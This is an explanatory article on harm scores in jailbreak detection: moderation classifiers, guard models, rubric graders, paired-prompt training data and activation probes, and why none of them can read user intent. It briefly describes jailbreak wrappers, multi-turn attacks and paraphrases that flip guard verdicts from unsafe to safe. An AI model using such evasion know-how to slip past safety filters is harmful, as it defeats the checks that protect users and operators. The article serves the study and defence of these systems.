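# Harm scores of single prompts as a stand-in for user intent in jailbreak detection

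## What a prompt's harm score measures and what it is taken to show

A harm score is a number that a program computes from a prompt to measure how harmful the prompt looks. Companies that offer large language models and businesses that build products on them compute these scores for users' messages. Papers and product pages also call the number a risk, sensitivity, severity or maliciousness score. Once it reaches a cutoff, the system can block the request, hand it to a less capable model or send it to a reviewer, and some providers also warn the user or suspend the account. Although the score is computed from text, companies often take these steps because they read it as a sign that the user means harm or is attempting a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to give help that its rules forbid).

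A system administrator and an intruder can send the same prompt asking how to find which services on a server accept connections without a password. The administrator has inherited the machine and wants to close whatever her predecessor left open, while the intruder has broken into someone else's network and wants to know where to go next. A scorer that receives only the text gives both prompts the same score, so no cutoff can separate the two users. If the score is 0.6, a system that blocks at 0.5 refuses the administrator as well as the intruder, and a system that blocks at 0.7 answers them both.

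A prompt's wording often reveals something about the user's intent. An intruder who writes that the server belongs to a former employer has revealed part of his purpose, and a scorer can detect that. But he can also leave this out or claim to run the server himself. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) raises this problem for any system that infers context from the request or the chat history, since the user supplies all of that context and can invent it. The paper's example is a biology question about viral surface proteins, which is harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. This is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A system that works from content alone must treat both kinds of sender the same way, so it either refuses a legitimate request (over-refusal) or answers a harmful one (under-refusal).

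### Four quantities behind one number

Talk of "harmful prompts" runs together four things that need separate names.

The harmfulness of the requested content is a property of the answer. Working instructions for a weapon, for example, are dangerous no matter who asks for them. Intent is what the user means to do with the answer, and it is the only difference between the administrator and the intruder. A wrapper is text that someone puts around a request to make a model comply, such as a role-play in which the model is supposed to have no rules. The outcome is whether the target model actually produces harmful output, which depends on the prompt, the model and its settings, and who judges the output.

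*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives notation for three of these. For a prompt x, H(x) is 1 if the underlying request is harmful, W(x) is 1 if a wrapper is present, and Yₘ(x) is 1 if the model m emits a harmful completion. A jailbreak has H = W = 1, and it works if Yₘ = 1 and fails if Yₘ = 0. The paper calls H "harmful intent", but H depends only on the prompt, so in the vocabulary above it is closer to the harmfulness of the request. A label for the user's intent, I(x, u), would also depend on the user u. For the server question, I(x, administrator) = 0 and I(x, intruder) = 1, but H(x) is the same for both.

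Any two of the four quantities can come apart:

| Pair | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|
| Requested content and intent | A researcher asks for a summary of a forum thread whose members are organising abuse of a real person. The summary contains harassing material; the researcher means no harm. |
| Requested content and wrapper | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker in one plain sentence. |
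| Requested content and outcome | A user asks for weapon instructions and the model refuses. |
| Intent and wrapper | A student pastes in a role-play preamble to get a blunter opinion of an essay. |
| Intent and outcome | The intruder receives an ordinary, correct answer about the server, and a safety judge marks it as harmless. |
| Wrapper and outcome | A user hides a request for malware inside a story and the model declines anyway. |

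The forum thread and the defamatory message come from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, label each conversation twice, once for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and once for content (harmful material in the conversation). If only the intent label is positive, someone probed the system and the model refused. If only the content label is positive, harmful material appeared despite a benign request, perhaps from a retrieved document. If both are positive and the system itself produced the material, a safeguard has failed.

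The split is useful because operators have different needs. The operator of a consumer chatbot may have no reason to act on intent, since asking breaks no policy, and may only need to keep harmful text off the screen. A company's security team may want a log of every attempt, refused or not. A classifier with one label per category doesn't let them choose between these. Earlier safety classifiers work that way, according to Berlin and Swanda. Berlin and Swanda's intent label still comes from the words of the conversation. It captures an attempt that shows in the text, such as the request for a defamatory message, but it would be the same for the administrator and the intruder.

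### Labels that borrow the word "intent"

Researchers often ask a language model to rate intent directly, and their instructions can easily confuse the user's intent with the risk posed by the request. A rating prompt in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the model a single query and tells it to assess how far the query presents a safety risk by requesting dangerous information. It then asks for a number that classifies the user's intent: 0 for definitely benign, 0.5 for unclear or dual-use, and 1 for definitely malicious. The model is thus asked to go from assessing the request to classifying the person's intent without any new information.

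A similar instruction in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) asks a model to state in one sentence what the user is "actually trying to achieve" and then to mark the prompt as harmful or safe. An OpenAI grader in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) receives somewhat more input, the conversation up to and including the last user message, and rates intent from 0 to 2. Its middle level again covers requests that appear benign but could serve a malicious user. One example is a person who asks for code to get back into their own account, when the same code could be used to break into other people's.

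The server question belongs at that middle level. The label is sensible for text that leaves the purpose open, but whoever runs the system still needs a rule for requests scored 0.5. The score is not a probability, and nothing in the rating instructions would make it mean that half the people who send the question are malicious.

Commercial scores have a narrower definition. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models defines each category score as the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the input contains content of that category. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is right about the picture, but nobody would take it as evidence about the person who uploaded it. The self-harm/intent category covers content in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm. It is reasonable to score a prompt for an intention its writer has stated,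 but the intruder has not stated one.

### Jailbreaks and the place of the prompt filter

In a single-turn jailbreak, the attacker puts the whole request into one message, often inside a wrapper, and revises the message after each failure. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over several messages that each look harmless, and may choose the next question based on the last answer. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that an ordinary curious user can produce the same sequence of turns, so a whole conversation, like a single prompt, can come from people with different intents.

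A prompt filter uses a classifier to score the user's message before the model starts to write. If the message passes, the model may still refuse it because of its training. An output filter scores what the model has written, before or while the user receives it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes both for the Azure OpenAI service, which returns an error when a prompt reaches a filtered severity level and withholds or cuts off a completion that reaches one. One set of classifiers grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four severity levels, while a separate yes-or-no classifier looks for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI offers developers another arrangement, in which a single call returns scores for both the input and the output. The model generates as usual, and the developer has to check the scores before showing anything to the user.

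A filter that checks the prompt before the model answers can prevent a dangerous response, but it has no access to the response itself. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) scores the response for this reason, noting that a polite answer without profanity can still contain detailed instructions for something illegal. For conversations, Shen and colleagues run their monitor after the model generates a response and before the user receives it. The same questions may be safe if the model is about to give general guidance and unsafe if it is about to supply the missing detail, and a check that reads only the questions cannot distinguish those cases.

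Output scores have a similar weakness. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. Scoring the output instead of the prompt also wouldn't distinguish the administrator from the intruder, because both would receive the same answer.

### Thresholds and error rates

A system acts when a prompt's harm score is at or above the threshold. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts, reviewers mark 100 of them as harmful, and the developer tries a threshold of 0.7. The counts in this example are invented.

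| | Score 0.7 or higher | Score below 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall. Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful text is rare, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 900 of these 1,000 prompts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, had this problem when they audited their annotators at OpenAI. Agreement between annotators and auditors could look excellent because nearly everything was harmless, so the team audited samples with a lot of suspected harmful text.

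Both rates describe one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Squaring all four scores would change which of them pass a cutoff of 0.5 but not the AUROC, which depends only on their order. A good AUROC therefore does not show that any particular threshold works well.

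An AUROC also means little without a definition of the positive cases. Suppose that, with the same four scores, only the prompt at 0.4 got a harmful answer from the model. If "positive" means a successful jailbreak, that prompt outscores one of the other three and the AUROC drops to 0.33, worse than chance. Luo and colleagues built a matched test to check whether real scores behave like this. If "positive" means a malicious sender, the administrator and the intruder tie because they sent the same text. That pair counts as half, and a better scorer of the same text can't raise that.

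### From judging posts to judging accounts

Harm scores came out of content moderation, where the usual question is whether a post may stay up. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) gives the common definition as a function fₚ(x), equal to 1 if the content x is harmful under the policy p and 0 otherwise. The function takes no information about the author. This is mostly good enough for a comment section, because an abusive comment does its damage when other people read it, and removing it helps whatever the author intended. With a prompt, however, the damage usually depends on what the model answers and what the user then does with the answer.

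One forerunner was Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for finding toxic comments online. Markov and colleagues built a broader classifier for OpenAI that covered sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, and they meant it for both model inputs and outputs. They acknowledged that their taxonomy does not account for context. For example, it classifies a death threat as violence, though the same sentence may be unobjectionable in a novel.

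Providers then began applying the scores to users. OpenAI now lists intervening with accounts that submit flagged content among the uses of its moderation results, along with filtering and human review, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block. In March 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced reporting on "potentially abusive end-users". In Microsoft's mid-2025 documentation of that feature, each user has an abuse score between 0 and 1 that a model derives from the user's requests and behaviour, and Microsoft advises customers to check it against other signals before suspending anyone. Microsoft's own abuse monitoring also considers "intentionality", such as recurring jailbreak attempts.

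OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. If a developer attaches an identifier to each end user, OpenAI can block an individual user instead of the whole organisation.

A record of many requests is better evidence of intent than one prompt, since anybody may send one odd question. But repeated requests can also have a legitimate reason, as when an administrator of two hundred servers asks the same question about each one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers temporary limits on access after suspicious activity, says that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work, and describes a reviewed programme through which such users can apply for access.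 OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

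## How a harm score is computed from the words of a prompt

The warnings, blocks and account reviews described above all start from a harm score, which programs compute in several ways. A category classifier gives a prompt one score for each type of harmful content. A guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) can answer a yes-or-no question, and the score then comes from the probability of a "Yes". Other systems have a language model grade the prompt on a numerical scale or apply a written rubric. Cruder scorers add up fixed weights for matching regular expressions, and probes compute a score from a model's internal activations. These scores are not interchangeable, even though many of them run from 0 to 1.

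### One score for each category

The main parts of the classifier that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022 are a transformer encoder, which turns the text into a long list of numbers, and a classification head, which turns that list into a score for each category. A head of this kind usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total t to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels that people gave to example texts, so nobody decides how many points a word is worth.

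The 2022 model had eight outputs, one for each of its five main categories and three for especially serious subtypes, such as hateful content that threatens violence. The current endpoint has thirteen categories and also accepts images, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. For the war film still from the previous section, the guide gives a violence score of 0.86, a graphic violence score of 0.38 and a sexual content score of about 0.0000002. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because one picture can belong to several categories.

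The endpoint also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category. In the film example it flags violence but not graphic violence, so the cutoff for graphic violence must be above 0.38, but the response doesn't include the cutoff. A contributor to *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, asked the company to publish it, because developers who want to set their own thresholds have to guess where OpenAI's are. Some categories only work for text, so a developer who sends an image alone gets a score of 0 for these even though the model hasn't checked them. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

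The administrator's question about unprotected services would probably get its highest score in the "illicit" category. OpenAI defines this category as content that gives advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, but its example, "how to shoplift", is a request for advice, so in practice the category covers requests too. The question's score depends on how closely it resembles the texts that annotators labeled illicit.

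Some categories are also harder to classify than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, where precision is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category and 1 is a perfect result. In tests from September 2024, the model reached 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure tends to be lower for rare categories even if the classifier is equally good, so the figures don't exactly rank the categories by difficulty. They still give reason to doubt that a score of 0.8 is equally reliable in every category.

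### Turning a "Yes" into a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Guard models can use these probabilities as a score. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of IBM models that work this way. The software puts the user's message into a template, along with a definition of the risk and a question about whether the message is harmful under that definition. The model must answer "Yes" or "No", and the software uses the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

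The model may spread its "Yes" over several tokens, for example with and without a capital letter. Granite Guardian therefore takes the 20 most probable tokens and adds up all those that contain "yes", then does the same for "no", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

score(unsafe) = sum of the probabilities of the "yes" tokens

score(safe) = sum of the probabilities of the "no" tokens

P(risk) = score(unsafe) / (score(unsafe) + score(safe))

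The paper writes the last step as a softmax over the logarithms of the two sums, which gives the same result because e raised to the power ln a is a.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "yes" 0.10 and "YES" 0.05, for a total of 0.60. "No" gets 0.25 and "no" gets 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The probability of risk is then 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. A program that counted only the exact words "Yes" and "No" would get 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. The remaining 0.10 went to other tokens and is left out of the calculation. Totals of 0.06 and 0.03 would therefore also give 0.67, even though 91% of the probability went to tokens that don't answer the question. This should be rare in a model trained to say "Yes" or "No", but it can't be detected from the score alone.

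A score of 0.67 means that the model assigns "Yes" twice the probability of "No" as the next word. Like the 0.5 on the intent scale in the previous section, the score doesn't show what share of senders are malicious. It also doesn't show what share of prompts with this score are harmful, unless someone has checked this on labelled prompts.

The score also depends on the definition of harm in the template, which an operator can replace. Under Granite Guardian's general definition, asking how to figure out a phone's PIN code is harmful. A thief might ask this, but so might someone locked out of a dead parent's phone. The paper's example of a jailbreaking prompt is even milder. The user is curious whether people follow general rules when they choose passwords. The prompt has no wrapper, and anyone preparing a security course could ask the same thing.

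Padhi and colleagues tested several guard models on a combined set of prompts and responses. The larger Granite Guardian model had an AUROC of 0.871, and its "Yes" or "No" answers caught 73.5% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma-27B, a much larger guard model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.772 but caught only 29.5%. Part of the gap may be because the team gave ShieldGemma only its "Dangerous Content" policy, while the test covered many kinds of harm. But the gap also shows that an even split between "Yes" and "No" can be a stricter cutoff in one model than in another.

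### Grading a prompt with number tokens

A yes-or-no question doesn't ask how bad a prompt is. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a language model for a grade instead. Their printed prompt describes a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 9 (actively dangerous, illegal or violent), lists the kinds of harm to consider and ends just before the grade. The software doesn't wait for the model to write a number. It reads the logits, the raw scores from which the model's probabilities come, for the number tokens only, and converts them into probabilities:

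pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/ρ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/ρ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for the number i, and ρ is a temperature. A higher ρ makes the probabilities more even. The grade is the average of the numbers, weighted by these probabilities.

SelfGrader does this twice. A second prompt asks how benign the same message is, again from 0 to 9, and the software reverses this grade before combining the two. If there are Q numbers on the scale, s⁺ is the maliciousness grade and s⁻ is the benignness grade, the final score is

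s = λs⁺ + (1 − λ)(Q − 1 − s⁻)

with λ normally set to 0.5. The system blocks the message if s is above the midpoint, (Q − 1)/2.

Suppose that for the maliciousness prompt the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the number 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 2. Then s⁺ is 3.0 + 2.1 + 0.4, or 5.5. For the benignness prompt it splits its probability evenly between 6 and 7, so s⁻ is 6.5, which becomes 2.5 when reversed. The final score is the average of 5.5 and 2.5, which is 4.0. This is below the midpoint of 4.5, so the message passes, although the maliciousness grade alone would have blocked it. SelfGrader also discards unlikely numbers before it averages, by default keeping only the most likely fifth of the scale. Here it would drop the 2, raising s⁺ to 6.4 and the final score to 4.4, and the message would still narrowly pass.

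Both prompts contain anchor examples, which are sample questions with grades already attached. A question about baking a chocolate cake gets a 0 for maliciousness, and one about blackmailing a coworker gets a 9. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write the examples from a list of harm categories, used the same model to filter them and then checked the survivors by hand. They removed one component at a time to see what each contributes, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the grader and a scale of 101 numbers:

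| Version of SelfGrader | Jailbreak prompts that got past it | Benign prompts it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without anchor examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Maliciousness prompt only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Benignness prompt only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

The last two rows suggest that the model's ratings are biased towards whichever quality the grading question names. When the question asks how malicious a message is, the model rates many harmless messages as malicious, and when it asks how benign a message is, the model misses many attacks. Averaging cancels much of this bias, but a score can still depend heavily on how a developer phrased the question, which has nothing to do with the user.

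The choice of anchors matters just as much. In another experiment, the team added medical questions to the anchors and graded them as forbidden, as an operator might if its chatbot must never give medical advice. The share of blocked questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while the false positive rate on everyday instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%. This is useful for an operator with unusual rules, but it means that the same question about a drug dose can go from safe to malicious when only the policy has changed.

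Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. With enough anchors, and under the paper's assumptions, the difference between the score and the ideal score is very likely to be at most

ξ_lab + ξ_ord + (Q − 1)(ε + ε_LM)

The terms stand for mistakes in the anchors' grades, a mismatch between the number scale and the rubric's levels, the error in inferring the rubric from examples, and the model's approximation error. If the last two add up to 0.05, they alone allow an error of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The "ideal score" in this theorem is the grade the rubric would give, so the bound doesn't cover mistakes about the user's purpose.

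### Written rubrics

The simplest way to get a grade from a language model is to describe the levels in words and have the model write a number, as in the 0-to-2 intent grader and the 0, 0.5 and 1 scale from the previous section. A program then extracts the number from the text. This works with any model, whereas SelfGrader needs access to logits, which some deployments don't provide. However, a written number doesn't show how probable the other grades were. In the worked example above, 6 is the most likely answer to the maliciousness prompt, but if the software samples the answer instead of taking the most likely one, the prompt being graded would get a 2 about one time in five.

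Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5 for writing anchors are themselves a rubric. On the benignness scale, violence gets 0, illegal activity such as hacking gets 0 to 2, deception gets 0 to 4, and useful everyday questions get 8 or 9. Grades from 4 to 6 are for a grey zone, where the administrator's question belongs, as it did on the shorter scales. The rubric doesn't define which requests count as grey, so that is left to the model.

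Examples can clarify what a rubric leaves vague. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests a version of this on social media posts. The model receives the written labelling policy, ten earlier decisions for each unsafe label, and ten safe posts for contrast. It judges the labels in three groups, and the software combines the three votes into a final label. These examples can make new decisions more consistent with earlier ones, but if moderators used to treat questions about open ports as suspicious, the model can learn to do the same.

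### How likely and how bad

A probability score estimates the likelihood that a text violates a rule, while a severity score grades how serious the violation is. People easily confuse the two. In the OpenAI forum thread, a developer who wanted to set a threshold for sexual images asked whether a score of 50% or more meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. It could mean either, because the score measures only confidence that the image belongs in the category. A clearly but mildly sexual picture can score higher than a blurry one that might be explicit.

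It is unclear whether OpenAI's scores can be read as probabilities. An earlier version of the documentation told developers not to read them that way, according to a copy a user posted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. The current guide omits that sentence and describes the scores only in terms of confidence.

Microsoft's Azure filter instead rates content at one of four severity levels, so an operator can allow mild violence in a story and block graphic violence. But the level alone doesn't indicate the classifier's confidence.

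The difference between how likely a prompt is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be matters most when one threshold covers very different harms. Suppose a scorer gives a probability of 0.95 to a request for a rude nickname and 0.20 to a request that may or may not be about building a weapon. A cutoff of 0.5 blocks the first and allows the second. If the operator considers the weapon a hundred times worse, the expected harm is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the nickname request and 0.20 × 100 = 20 for the weapon request, so the weapon request should rank higher. Nobody has a reliable table of such weights, but every threshold implicitly assumes some.

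Markov and colleagues gave the worst subtypes their own outputs, so a developer can set a low cutoff for threatening hate and a higher one for hate in general. SelfGrader's average mixes likelihood and severity. A score of 5 can mean that the model put most of the probability near the middle of the scale, or that it split the probability evenly between 1 and 9. An operator might want to let the first message through and send the second to a reviewer, but can't tell them apart from the average.

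### Where the labels come from

Every scorer described here depends on people's judgement about which texts are harmful, either in its training data or in its anchors and instructions. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI took much of their training text from the company's own traffic, after masking personal information, because models trained on public datasets did poorly on what users sent. Harmful texts were rare in that traffic. For example, only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. The team therefore scored a large random sample with the existing classifier and gave annotators some texts chosen at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5. They also had GPT-3 write examples for the rarest categories.

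The annotators worked from written definitions that drew fine distinctions. For example, a neutral statement about an ethnic group is not a violation, a derogatory stereotype about the group is one, and a call for violence against it is a more serious one. The team met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. To find labelling mistakes, they split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They audited a sample of the disagreements between the model and the labels, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole batch. OpenAI's developer note from June 2026 describes much the same process for the current model, with anonymised real data, expert annotation and some synthetic text.

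A classifier trained on careful labels can still give harmless words a high score. An early version of the OpenAI model scored the two words "black women" high for hate, presumably because hateful texts in its training data often mentioned such groups. The team added 69,000 synthetic sentences in which the same insult was aimed either at a group of people or at an object such as a blanket. The average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

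Padhi and colleagues published the instructions for Granite Guardian's annotators. Three people independently labelled each item, starting with 7,000 prompts from a public dataset on harmless behaviour, each paired with a model's response. They had to mark a prompt as unsafe if it fell into one of six categories, such as violence or jailbreaking, or if it was "unsafe by common-sense" and an AI model shouldn't answer it. For that last criterion, annotators had to judge how a model ought to behave. They saw the text but couldn't find out who wrote it or why. The paper lists eighteen annotators, all in the United States, so "common sense" here means the views of a fairly small group. They agreed least often about jailbreaking, with an agreement score of 0.725 for prompts, compared with 0.894 for unethical behaviour.

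Granite Guardian's developers also trained it on prompts written by other language models, so there was no human sender whose intent could be recorded. ToxicChat, one of the datasets used to test Granite Guardian, consists of queries that people sent to a public chatbot in spring 2023, but its labels for toxicity and jailbreaking describe only the queries. No one asked the senders in any of these cases what they wanted the answer for. A dataset with that information may exist, but it would be difficult to build because people with bad intentions would have reason to lie.

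### Turning a written policy into paired prompts

Developers can also write a policy first and generate the training prompts from it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in taking this approach. Its policy consists of 29 files on harmful topics and 17 on everyday ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that also appear in legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most easily confused with harmful ones. The arson entry, for example, lists the word "accelerant" and requests about fire investigation.

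A language model then writes prompts in pairs. One prompt asks for something the policy forbids, and its partner stays on the same topic and keeps much of the vocabulary but uses one of nine legitimate framings, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. If both an arsonist's request and an investigator's question contain "accelerant", the classifier can't label both correctly from that word alone. The developers also put the same role-play frames and formatting tricks around harmful and harmless prompts, so that these don't predict the label on their own. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary.

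The two prompts in a pair differ in what they ask for as well as in apparent intent, although the report describes them as differing only in intent. No arsonist or investigator wrote them, so the "intent" is a framing that a model added to the text. The rules also forbid operational detail in the harmless prompt. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn that asking how investigators detect an accelerant is safer than asking how to use it. This distinction is useful and should reduce false positives for historians and journalists. But the pairs can't teach a classifier to separate the administrator from the intruder, because their prompts are identical and identical prompts with opposite labels are useless for training. The administrator also needs the practical detail that the harmless examples leave out.

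The policy gives each topic one of four risk tiers by severity, from "sensitive" up to "critical". The tier affects how many kinds of related but harmless content the developers include. The output contains a safe-or-unsafe verdict, a policy category and a confidence value, but not the tier. Instead, the developers set a separate threshold for each label, so that riskier categories can have a lower one.

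HaloGuard's developers also reviewed 1,420 cases in which their model disagreed with public benchmarks. They concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them, that the model was wrong in 45.6%, and that the rest were debatable. The supposed benchmark errors include a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you" and one for a plan for world domination, both labelled harmful. Most people would probably agree with the developers on these two, but the developers judged their own model by their own policy, so the 51.5% mostly measures how far that policy differs from the ones behind the benchmarks. Correcting for the labels they considered wrong lowered the smaller model's rate of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%, which shows how much a reported error rate depends on whose labels are used.

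### When the wording changes and the meaning doesn't

If a score measured what a text asks for, rephrasing the text shouldn't change it much. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six guard models. They used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and to discard paraphrases that had changed the meaning, then scored each original and its paraphrases. In this study a high score means safe. The table gives the share of originals for which at least one paraphrase ended up on the other side of 0.5:

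| Guard model | Original scored 0.25 or lower (unsafe) | Original scored between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original scored 0.75 or higher (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

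Responses that the models considered clearly safe almost always stayed safe. The changes in the middle column aren't surprising, since a small shift can move a score of 0.45 across the threshold. The left column is more worrying, because rewording changed confident "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The rates are probably somewhat inflated, because one deviating paraphrase is enough to count and originals with more paraphrases have more chances to fail. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell into the left column.

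In the paper's opening example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The word "unsafe" seems to have lowered the second score, even though a polite refusal is hardly unsafe. The example is imperfect because the second refusal also implies that the conversation was unsafe, so a reader might not call it a pure paraphrase of the first.

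Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. When they used the average score as the training target, the models became more consistent but drifted towards classifying everything as safe, and their accuracy fell. They got better results with a target that leans towards the lower scores when a few paraphrases look unusually safe. It cut the variation between paraphrases by about 58% and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the models hadn't seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of clearly safe responses whose classification changed in these styles rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

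These experiments changed the wording of responses, so they don't directly measure how much rewording a prompt would change its score. But the same guard models score prompts by the same method, so prompt scores are probably unstable too. HaloGuard's development provides some evidence about prompts, though it involves translation rather than paraphrase. An early version was trained on harmful prompts in many languages but harmless ones only in English, and it flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The developers then added harmless translations. In their multilingual test, the released 0.8B model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 22.1% in English. They attribute the gap to limited training data in the Indic languages.

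## Harm scores read from a model's internal activations

Running a guard model next to the chatbot takes memory and time. A probe is a small classifier that instead computes a harm score from the numbers the chatbot itself produces when it processes a prompt, before it writes an answer. Anthropic uses one in its Constitutional Classifiers++ safeguard. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who only sends prompts to another company's model can't build one.

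### From a hidden state to a score

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list often has 4,096 numbers. Probes usually read the last token's hidden state, because the model can use the whole prompt when computing it.

A linear probe works like the classification head of a category classifier, applied to the hidden state h and with a constant b added:

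t = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

The logistic function again converts t to a score. To train the probe, developers run labelled prompts through the chatbot, record the hidden states and fit the probe's weights, without changing the chatbot. The probe's weights define a direction in a space with d dimensions, and t grows as the hidden state moves along it.

The simplest way to find a harm direction is to subtract the average hidden state of safe prompts from that of harmful ones. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for safe ones. The difference is (2, 1), so the first number gets twice the weight of the second. However, the first number might vary a lot among prompts with the same label, perhaps because it depends on their length. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, it divides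 each difference by the variance within the groups. With variances of 4 and 0.25, the weights become 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the second number gets eight times the weight of the first.

Probes can't separate the administrator from the intruder either, because the same text produces the same hidden states.

### HERALD and the path across layers

Most probes read one layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use all of them. They fit a harm direction v for each layer with LDA and compute the cosine between that direction and the last token's hidden state:

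p = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the hidden state, so it is easier to compare across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts started near 0, rose through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or higher. Benign prompts stayed flat or fluctuated around 0. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this pattern to early layers mostly processing the surface of a text, such as its words and punctuation, while later ones process its meaning.

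Their detector, HERALD, describes this path with seven features. The table gives their values for two invented prompts in a model with only four layers. Across those layers, prompt A has projections of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and prompt B has 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.4. The onset layer is the first layer whose projection exceeds a set threshold, here 0.25.

| Feature | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at the last layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
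| Average projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total rise from first to last layer | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average curvature | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of steps that go up | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Onset layer | 3 | 4 |
| Projection at the onset layer | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A detector that used only the projection at the last layer would treat the two prompts alike. HERALD instead passes all seven features to a neural network with 288 parameters and flags the prompt if the output is at least 0.5. For a model with 32 layers, the stored directions take up 262 KB, compared with about 14 GB for a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

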